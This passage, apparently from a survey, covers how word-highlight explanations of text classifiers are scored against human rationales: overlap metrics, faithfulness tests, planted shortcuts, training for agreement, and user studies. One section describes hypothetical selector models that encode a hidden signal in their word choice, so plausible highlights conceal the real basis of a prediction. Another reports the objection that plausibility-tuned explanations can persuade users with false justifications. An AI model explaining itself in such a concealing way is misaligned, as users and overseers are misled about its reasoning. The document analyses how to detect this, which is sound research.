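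A fair comparison also needs an attribution method, such as integrated gradients, run on the same model and selecting the same number of words. Its scores should explain the label the model gave, and the ranking should include only tokens from the review. Brandl and Eberle found that attribution methods often gave the highest scores to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens the input. If included, these tokens would take up places in the selection, although no annotator could have marked them.

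Fayyaz and colleagues set the length of the model's rationales by giving it the number of words people had marked in each text. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's token-F1 on FEVER from 29.5 to 43.2. An ordinary user would not have this word count, so the higher score measures how well the model chooses words when given the number to choose.

### Agreement with human rationales

The revised version of Brandl and Eberle's study tests four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma3, Llama3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. Each model first classified a text. For reviews and news articles, the researchers asked for reasons only if the label was correct. The table shows the range of Cohen's kappa across the models.

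| Texts | Average tokens | κ with human rationales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English film reviews | 21 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| News articles: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
| News articles: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |
| News articles: abusive working and living conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
| News articles: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Evidence for and against climate claims | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

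The news articles all come from one collection annotated for signs of forced labour, so length alone can't explain the differences between the four signs. Brandl and Eberle point out that overtime and violence have obvious keywords, such as "hours" and "sexual", while abuse of vulnerability is mostly described in general words such as "workers". Agreement on film reviews is therefore a poor guide to agreement on harder tasks. For climate claims, the human annotators agreed with one another at only 0.36, so the low figures partly reflect the difficulty of the annotation.

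Fayyaz and colleagues compared the words that models gave as reasons when prompted with the words chosen by attribution scores, using the datasets e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios. In MedicalBios, the task is to identify a person's medical occupation from a biography. Input×Gradient, one of the attribution methods, multiplies each token's vector by the gradient. The target for every method in the table was the number of words that people had marked, and the scores are token-F1.

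| Model and method | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 40.1 | 26.2 | 44.1 |
| Mistral-7B, Input×Gradient | 40.5 | 36.4 | 40.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 45.7 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, Input×Gradient | 35.4 | 31.0 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 43.1 | 28.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Input×Gradient | 44.6 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 52.5 | 43.2 | 60.8 |
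| Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution usually matches human rationales better than prompted words do, especially after fine-tuning on each task. Before fine-tuning, though, prompted words matched human rationales better than Input×Gradient did on MedicalBios for all three open models. On FEVER, the open models' prompted words scored below randomly chosen words. One possible reason is that FEVER's gold rationales are long passages, and a model asked for a long list of single words may return too few valid ones.

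### Agreement without matching faithfulness

To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the selected words and counted how often the predicted label changed. The test did not work for some models before fine-tuning, because no choice of words could have scored well. Llama-2 and Llama-3 predicted "entailment" for over 80% of the e-SNLI pairs, and masking the entire input changed fewer than 2% of Mistral's and Llama-2's predictions on e-SNLI and FEVER.

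Fine-tuning made the test more informative. Each cell below gives token-F1 followed by the percentage of labels that changed.

| Fine-tuned model and method | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 35.3 / 16.3 | 26.5 / 7.3 | 45.0 / 8.8 |
| Mistral-7B, Input×Gradient | 42.7 / 41.3 | 39.2 / 11.7 | 45.4 / 16.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 44.3 / 33.0 | 20.4 / 8.3 | 50.5 / 14.2 |
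| Llama-2-7B, Input×Gradient | 46.4 / 46.0 | 38.1 / 11.3 | 35.4 / 16.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 30.0 / 22.3 | 32.6 / 11.3 | 59.8 / 16.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Input×Gradient | 49.2 / 46.0 | 36.3 / 14.0 | 46.7 / 18.8 |

In all nine comparisons, masking the words selected by Input×Gradient changed more labels than masking the words the model gave when prompted. On MedicalBios, the two Llama models' prompted words agreed with human rationales better than Input×Gradient's words did, by 13 to 15 points. Masking the prompted words changed the labels of only about three fewer biographies per model, so the two methods were effectively equal in faithfulness there despite the large gap in plausibility.

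The e-SNLI results may make prompted words look worse than they are. Masking these words changed fewer labels than masking random words for both Mistral (16.3% against 27.0%) and Llama-3 (22.3% against 28.3%). However, the experiment capped the number of masked words without requiring every method to reach the cap, so fewer words may have been masked when a reply included invalid ones. Fine-tuning for classification may also have damaged the models' ability to explain, as Llama-3's token-F1 for prompted words on e-SNLI fell from 43.1 to 30.0.

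Brandl and Eberle reached a more favourable conclusion. They masked words step by step and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the words the model gave as its reasons caused the steepest early drop. But a self-explanation does not rank its words, so they searched for the masking order with the largest effect, while for the attribution methods they used each method's own ranking. When they masked the self-explanation in random order, the steep early drop disappeared. They ran the same search for human rationales, and the models' words were at least as effective overall. This was true even for abuse of vulnerability, where agreement with people was lowest, so disagreement with the gold rationale did not mean that a model had listed irrelevant words.

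Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and found that self-explanations can correlate with human judgement without fully following the model's decision process. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that seeing a model's free-text explanations improved other models' accuracy in predicting its behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This makes it hard to dismiss self-explanations altogether, but the experiment does not test whether a list of highlighted words is faithful.

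### Rationales for a missing word

A language model can also be tested without prompting it for an explanation. In *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) hid one word or phrase in each text and had people mark the tokens needed to guess it. This benchmark, the second from the group at Baidu, covers English and Chinese. In one example, the model must fill the gap in "The country ___ is located directly to the east of Belgium".

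The rationales have to be sufficient and compact, but Shen and colleagues consider comprehensiveness unsuitable for this task, probably because the model chooses from its whole vocabulary instead of two labels. Even without "east" and "Belgium", the word "country" rules out most of the vocabulary. If annotators had to keep marking words until the remaining words gave no support to "Germany", they would mark most of the sentence, and the rationale would no longer be compact.

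The table shows the Chinese results for ERNIE-base, a language model from Baidu, with attention weights as the explanation.

| Ability tested | Rationale ratio | Correct first guesses | Token-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | 20.7% | 64.3% | 0.50 |
| Word meaning | 27.1% | 50.6% | 0.49 |
| Factual knowledge | 51.5% | 4.5% | 0.71 |
| Reasoning | 43.4% | 25.0% | 0.66 |
| Arithmetic | 54.5% | 0.3% | 0.69 |

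The model got almost every arithmetic problem wrong, yet its attention weights matched the human marks better in arithmetic than in grammar. This is largely because of the rationale ratio, since random selection would score about 0.55 in arithmetic and 0.21 in grammar. After correcting for chance, the scores for all five abilities are 30% to 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Even so, the attention weights in arithmetic pick out some of the numbers and words a person would need, although the model fails to calculate the answer.

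### Language models as annotators

Marking rationales by hand is slow, so some researchers have a language model do it. Fayyaz and colleagues' experiment tests this directly because they gave the models the correct label before asking for the words, as dataset builders do with human annotators. GPT-4 Turbo's token-F1 of 43 to 61 was well above chance on e-SNLI and MedicalBios, but low for a replacement annotator. In ERASER, individual e-SNLI annotators reached an F1 of 80 against their majority, although that comparison favours people. GPT-4 Turbo is a 2024 model, and newer ones may do better.

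Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark thousands of training texts from SST-2 and CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. He then trained a small network to predict the marks from a BERT classifier's attention weights. On HateXplain, whose rationales come from people, the network reached a token-F1 of 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of 13 other explanation methods. Training on Claude's marks evidently helped the network predict human ones. However, Mihaila had calibrated Claude's annotation process on HateXplain, so the dataset was not entirely new to the system. The network could also vary the number of tokens it selected, while the other methods had to select nine.

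The risk is greater if a model also writes the test rationales. Suppose one model marks only {superb, lovely} in the example review. A second model that selects words in a similar way lists the same two and gets a token-F1 of 1.00, while an attribution method that finds {acting, superb, music, lovely} gets 0.67. The scores are reversed when the human union is the reference. Models trained on similar text, or on each other's output, may select similar words, and a model would then score higher for resembling the annotating model. Having people correct the annotating model's marks may not solve this, since they may accept any that look reasonable.

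A similar overlap can arise during development. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) replaced LIME's deletions with fluent substitutions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used Claude's rationales for SST-2 and CoLA to refine the instructions for those substitutions. The final test used human rationales, which avoids the most direct circularity. But Claude's selection of sentiment words could still influence both the substitutions and the instructions, even though the classifier being explained was BERT. To check for this, a project could have people mark a sample of texts from scratch and see whether the methods keep the same ranking.

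### Rationales in the training data

Public test sets can end up in a language model's training data. If the training data includes the texts and labels, the model may classify those texts unusually well. If it also includes the human rationales, the model may reproduce them when asked for its reasons, and token-F1 would partly measure memorization. Brandl and Eberle assume that most current models were trained on the English SST, and they can't rule out that the training data also included rationales. They do not measure either effect.

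Their results don't show whether memorised rationales raise agreement. Agreement is highest on SST and lower on the forced-labour articles, which they think are less likely to be in the training data, but those articles are also much longer and harder. The climate rationales were newly collected, so models trained before their release can't have memorised them, but that task is difficult even for people. A more direct test would be to collect new rationales for film reviews written after a model's training ended, then compare its token-F1 on them with its token-F1 on older reviews of similar length and difficulty. The new rationales would have to stay private, because later models could train on them if they were published.

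## Reading the scores: what agreement with people can and cannot show

Suppose a method explains the positive prediction for "The plot drags , but the acting is superb and the music is lovely ." with {but, the, music}. Only "music" is among the four gold words, so token-F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 4) ≈ 0.29, barely above the 0.23 expected from three tokens chosen at random. A problem with the classifier, the explanation method, the annotators or the metric could have produced this low score.

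### Four causes of a low score

| Possible cause | In the example | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model uses other words | The classifier learned that reviews containing "but the" tend to be positive | Delete or replace "but" and "the", and see whether the prediction changes |
| The method misreports the model | The classifier relies on "superb" and "lovely", but the method ranks them too low | Test the method on a similar model in which researchers planted the decisive words |
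| The annotators left out valid evidence | "But" helps a reader weigh the praise against the complaint | Ask new annotators about the disputed words without saying where they came from |
| The metric distorts the result | "Superb" and "lovely" rank fourth and fifth, but the method could select only three words | Recalculate with other values of k and with a measure of the whole ranking |

Recalculating takes the least work, so it makes sense to start there. If "superb" and "lovely" do rank fourth and fifth, token-F1 rises to 0.67 at k = 5. The choice of metric can matter just as much for a whole study. Across the configurations that Muscato and colleagues tested, token-F1 correlated at 0.78 with IOU but only 0.50 with AUPRC. The correlation between IOU and AUPRC was 0.01, so a configuration's IOU score gave almost no indication of its AUPRC. Their use of graded human marks for AUPRC may explain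 some of the mismatch.

Overlap can't separate the first two causes in the table, because a model that uses "but" and a method that wrongly reports "but" produce the same list of words. Telling them apart requires checking how the prediction changes when the words are removed or replaced. For the classifier in the earlier deletion example, removing "superb" and "lovely" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.15. If removing "but" and "the" hardly changes the probability, the method has wrongly reported what this classifier uses. Replacing the words is a safer test than deleting them because the classifier still gets a complete sentence.

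### A high score from a method that ignores the model

A program with a list of positive words would highlight "superb" and "lovely" in the example review. Its token-F1 would be 0.67 for every classifier, because the program never runs one. Real explanation methods do use the classifier, but their results may depend on it less than they seem to. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, mention an earlier finding that many methods give reasonable-looking explanations even for random neural networks.

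One check is to run the method on a copy of the classifier with random weights and score the result against the same gold rationales. If the overlap hardly falls, the original score had little to do with what the classifier had learned. Another check is to look at wrong predictions. When a classifier labels the example review negative, "superb" and "lovely" are unlikely to be the reason. If the method still highlights them, its highlights probably reflect the text rather than the prediction.

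A score can also be high because of how people annotated the texts or how the metric works. If they marked half of each text, randomly chosen words will score well too, and a random baseline shows how well. If they corrected a method's highlights, having new annotators mark the texts from scratch can show whether this inflated the score.

### Whether human rationales can test faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not use human rationales, because these reflect people's assumptions about what a model should do, while the tests are meant to establish what it does. Token-F1, for example, doesn't use the classifier's output, so an explanation would get the same high score whether the classifier used the highlighted words or ignored them.

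One reply is that overlap becomes informative about the model once other tests have shown that the explanation method is faithful. If such a method highlights words that no annotator marked, and the annotation is complete, the model is using something that people don't regard as a reason. An explanation revealed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" in this way. This reply is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, because the evidence for faithfulness still has to come from other tests. The overlap score then measures how closely the model's reasons match human ones, rather than the quality of the explanation.

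Agreement with human marks is the goal when an explanation is meant to show readers the evidence in a text. For example, a moderator with hundreds of comments to check may want to see the insults highlighted, regardless of what made the classifier flag each comment. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts a similar use for written explanations from language models. These can help to communicate a possible reason, assist annotation or suggest hypotheses, but they don't identify the source of a decision.

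*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) reports Jacovi and Goldberg's 2021 ethical objection that a system built for plausibility is designed to convince its users, possibly with false justifications. The objection is strongest when users assume the highlights show the model's reasoning. A label such as "passages that support this decision" would reduce the risk but not remove it. If the classifier misclassifies the example review as negative, highlighting "plot drags" shows readers real evidence but draws their attention away from the praise.

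### Shortcuts planted by the researchers

Researchers can test a method without human rationales by training a model whose decisive words they know. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted made-up tokens at random positions in texts from SST-2, IMDb and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. Those tokens determined the label, regardless of the rest of the text. The altered examples made the datasets 20% larger, and the rest of the data stayed mostly unchanged.

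The simplest shortcut is a single token that determines the label. In the "token in context" version, that token does so only if a companion token also appears in the text. In the "ordered pair" version, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first.

Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test sets in which every text contained a shortcut, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The ordinary words in those texts therefore did not help predict the labels. A faithful method should rank the planted tokens highest, and a program that highlights sentiment words would score zero.

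The table shows precision on SST-2, which is the share of a method's top one or two tokens that were planted. "Gradient length" scores a token by the length of its gradient vector.

| Method | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
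| Input×Gradient | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of placeholder tokens | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient length is nearly perfect on BERT, where its lowest precision across the three datasets is 0.87. On the LSTM, it typically finds only one of the two planted tokens. Integrated gradients does much better on the LSTM than on BERT, where it has the same precision as the simpler Input×Gradient when used with the usual baseline of zeros. Calculating the integral in 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference.

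These results make comparisons between models harder to interpret. If integrated gradients agrees better with people on an LSTM than on BERT, the LSTM may use more human-like evidence, or the method may describe the LSTM more accurately. The same doubt applies to comparisons between methods. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, LIME had a higher token-F1 than integrated gradients for both RoBERTa models on sentiment and similarity in both languages. LIME also finds planted tokens more reliably on BERT, so the lower scores for integrated gradients may partly reflect errors in the method. But RoBERTa is a different model, and the two studies may not have used the same settings.

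A planted token is an unusually clear target because it is new to the vocabulary and always predicts the label. Natural shortcuts are less reliable and often mixed with real evidence, so a method that finds planted tokens may still miss natural shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues trained only one model per setting. A method can also pass their test but be unsuitable for comparison with human rationales. For example, gradient length has no sign, so it can't separate evidence for the label from counter-evidence.

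Some shortcuts would not show up as disagreement with people. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDb largely ignored the rest of the review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". An annotator might well mark that rating as a reason for the label. A faithful explanation would then have a high token-F1, and the score would not show that the classifier had largely ignored everything else.

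### Selections that carry a hidden signal

Zheng and colleagues describe how a model that selects words and then classifies them could still make predictions for reasons the selected words don't show, even though the classifying network receives only those words. A network first reads the whole text and makes a prediction. The selector then passes on one word if the prediction is positive and two if it is negative, and the classifying network learns to infer the prediction from the number of words.

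This resembles the code that Yu and colleagues warned about, which they tried to prevent by penalising selections that omit useful evidence. Zheng and colleagues reply that the selector could pass on the signal along with all the relevant words. The classifying network would use only the signal, and the relevant words would make the selection look more reasonable.

A less obvious version selects the three most positive words when the hidden prediction is positive and the three most negative when it is negative. For the example review, it might select "superb", "lovely" and "music". Token-F1 against the four gold words is then 0.86, the highest possible score for three words. The hidden network may have predicted "positive" for any reason, perhaps because the text mentions music. Deletion tests could reveal this, but only if the evaluator removes words from the original review and reruns the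 whole system rather than just the classifying network.

Zheng and colleagues constructed these cases to make an argument and did not find them in trained models. Their experiments concern a related problem, that people can't predict what a selector will choose. They trained two selector models on SST with five sentiment labels and replaced single words with synonyms. Even when the prediction stayed the same, the selection changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, about 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one.

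They then asked graduate students who knew machine learning to match selections to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would give 40 on average. With only 80 answers, this result is consistent with guessing, but also with a modest ability to predict the selector. Unstable selections, like a low MAP, are a reason for suspicion but not evidence of a hidden signal.

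### Training a model to agree with people

Instead of only measuring agreement, researchers can train for it. Explanation regularisation adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss when the model's importance scores differ from human marks:

total loss = classification loss + λ × difference from the human rationale

The number λ controls how much agreement counts. The hope is that a model relying on the words people consider relevant will also work on unfamiliar texts. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) trained models on SST and tested them on reviews from other sources. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two ways of measuring the difference, with importance scores from Input×Gradient.

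| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movie Reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| With rationales, mean absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| With rationales, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 |

Accuracy on SST barely changed. On the unfamiliar datasets, training with mean absolute error improved performance, while order loss, which only requires marked words to score above unmarked ones, reduced it. But when Joshi and colleagues trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, order loss worked best, raising macro-F1 from 46.2 to 55.3.

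They also replaced the human marks with a general list of sentiment words. With the list, the models did about as well on unfamiliar reviews, scoring 95.8% on Movie Reviews compared with 94.8% for the text-specific marks. They did worse with the list on tests of altered sentences, so the text-specific marks seem to add something. But the main gain didn't depend on knowing why people chose each label.

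The gain on Movie Reviews is uncertain. Joshi and colleagues averaged three training runs, and the standard deviation for models trained on labels alone was 6.8 points, more than the gain of 5.7. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) ran a similar experiment 15 times. Training with Input×Gradient scores left macro-F1 on Movie Reviews at about 91, while training with attention weights raised it to 93.1. Kamp and colleagues also cite work in which guidance from rationales did not necessarily improve results on unfamiliar data.

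To test whether the trained models relied more on the marked words, Ferreira and colleagues measured how well those words agreed with the attention weights used in training and with explanation methods not used in training. Their measure, AUC, is about 50 when tokens are ranked at random. It rose from 35.6 to 78.6 for the attention weights, but went from 58.5 to 58.4 for DecompX, a method that follows each token's contribution through all the layers. The model had learned to produce human-like attention weights in its last layer, while the computation in the lower layers had hardly changed.

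Ferreira and colleagues forced down the penalty on a measure that combines attention from all layers, and this produced a change that was detectable with other methods. The score for a version of DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3. But macro-F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST and from 91.0 to 89.6 on Movie Reviews. The models that relied more on plausible words generalised worse, so greater reliance on those words probably doesn't explain the improvements from ordinary explanation regularisation. The evidence comes from one transformer and one task.

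Once a model has been trained on human marks, its agreement with them is no longer independent evidence about its reasons. An ordinary classifier's loss doesn't reward importance scores for matching human marks, so a match must have some other cause. When the loss does reward a match, that reward explains the agreement. The high token-F1 scores that Muscato and colleagues obtained from attention weights trained on human marks therefore show mainly that the training worked. To learn more about such a model, an evaluator needs a deletion test or an explanation method that the training didn't use. Testing on held-out texts is not enough, because the model has learned to produce such weights on new texts too.

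### What a list of words cannot express

Suppose one classifier predicts "positive" if a review contains "superb" or "lovely", and another only if it contains both. For the example review, which contains both words, a method that divides credit evenly gives each word half the credit for both classifiers. Yet removing "lovely" changes only the second classifier's prediction. Because the highlights are the same, comparing them with a gold rationale can't reveal how the decision rules differ. Rationale sets record such alternatives for human readers, but most explanation methods provide only one score per word.

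Explanations that score pairs can express part of this. In the example about a man who "sits" and a man who is "laying" on a couch, a pair score can show that the contradiction lies between these two words. Sun and colleagues compared explanations that score single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of longer spans across 12 combinations of model, dataset and underlying method. Each pair links the two sentences of an input, and they built the span pairs by grouping related token pairs.

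Pairs of spans agreed better with human marks than single tokens did, and had the best sufficiency in seven of the 12 combinations. Single tokens often agreed with people less than random words did, but they were the most comprehensive in seven combinations. Token pairs were the most comprehensive in the other five. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower comprehensiveness of spans to extra words that give context but don't affect the prediction. The most plausible form of explanation was not the one that best identified what the prediction depended on, perhaps because these extra words also make spans look more natural to people.

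Sun and colleagues broke the pairs up into individual tokens to make all three types comparable, so the agreement scores that cover all three don't show whether a method links the right words. Spans may also owe part of their advantage to people's tendency to mark phrases. Spans still did better than token pairs in a separate comparison that kept the links, but this design doesn't cover interactions within one text, such as "not good" in a review.

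### Whether highlights help people

Sun and colleagues also tested whether explanations make a model easier to predict. Pairs of spans were most useful in nine of the 12 combinations, with gains of up to 7.9 F1 points. But they used another neural network rather than people to make the predictions, and they justify this by citing a correlation with human studies.

Studies with people have been less encouraging. In an experiment in *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), crowd workers saw 40 film reviews with explanations of a model's predictions, then guessed the model's output for 20 reviews without explanations. The explanations did not clearly help. An earlier study by Hase and Bansal, with 16 or 32 training examples, also found no significant differences between methods.

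In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave 173 participants more opportunity to learn. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task on which people reach only about 60% accuracy and BERT reaches 90%. Participants guessed the model's prediction, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence without changing the experience described. They could watch the prediction change as they typed. They saw highlights in the training rounds but not the test rounds.

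| Help during training, BERT | Correct guesses | Predictions reversed in test rounds | Average fall in confidence in test rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Word weights from a simple model imitating BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same weights and a list of the strongest words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

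No explanation significantly improved the guesses. Integrated gradients helped people edit the reviews while the highlights were visible, but the benefit disappeared in the test rounds. The list of strongest words had a clear and lasting effect. It described the classifier's general behavior, which participants could apply to a new review, whereas LIME and integrated gradients explained one text at a time.

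Highlights can direct people's actions without making those actions more effective. When people who saw LIME's highlights replaced words, 67% of their first replacements were among the top fifth of highlighted words, yet they reversed no more predictions than people without explanations.

Arora and colleagues did not compare the highlights with human rationales, and people find the task so difficult that they may agree little on which highlights are plausible. The results therefore can't show whether a higher token-F1 would help users. To test that, researchers would need to vary the highlights' plausibility while keeping their faithfulness constant.

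Explanations can help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't describe how the model works. The content words would probably also overlap more with a gold rationale than the punctuation would.

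### Reading a results table

Suppose researchers train a classifier only on labels, then apply two explanation methods, P and Q, to it on several hundred film reviews. Both methods select the same number of words from each review. The gold rationale contains every word that at least one annotator marked. The differences below are too large to be due to the choice of reviews. All the numbers are invented.

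| Selected words | Token-F1 | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method P | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Method Q | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Random words | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

P agrees with the annotators more closely than Q does. Its score is about halfway from chance to a perfect match, while Q's is about a fifth of the way. On these figures, P is the better choice for showing readers the evidence for a label.

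Q is better at finding words that affect this classifier's predictions. P's low comprehensiveness alone would not count heavily against it, since a method that finds one complete reason leaves any others in the text. But a complete reason that the classifier uses should keep the classifier's confidence high by itself, and P's sufficiency is hardly better than that of random words. Q is therefore the better starting point for a developer looking for the cause of a wrong prediction.

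The classifier barely responds to the words P selected, so P's token-F1 of 0.62 is not evidence that the classifier reasons as people do. Q's lower token-F1 doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut, either. Q may work by deleting words, as LIME does, which would favour it in both deletion tests, so the researchers should first check whether it finds planted shortcuts in the same type of model. They should then read the words that Q selected but the annotators didn't mark, and replace them, keeping the sentences complete, to see whether the prediction changes. If those words are praise that the annotators overlooked, the gold rationale needs correcting, but if they are the names of cinemas, the classifier has learned a shortcut.
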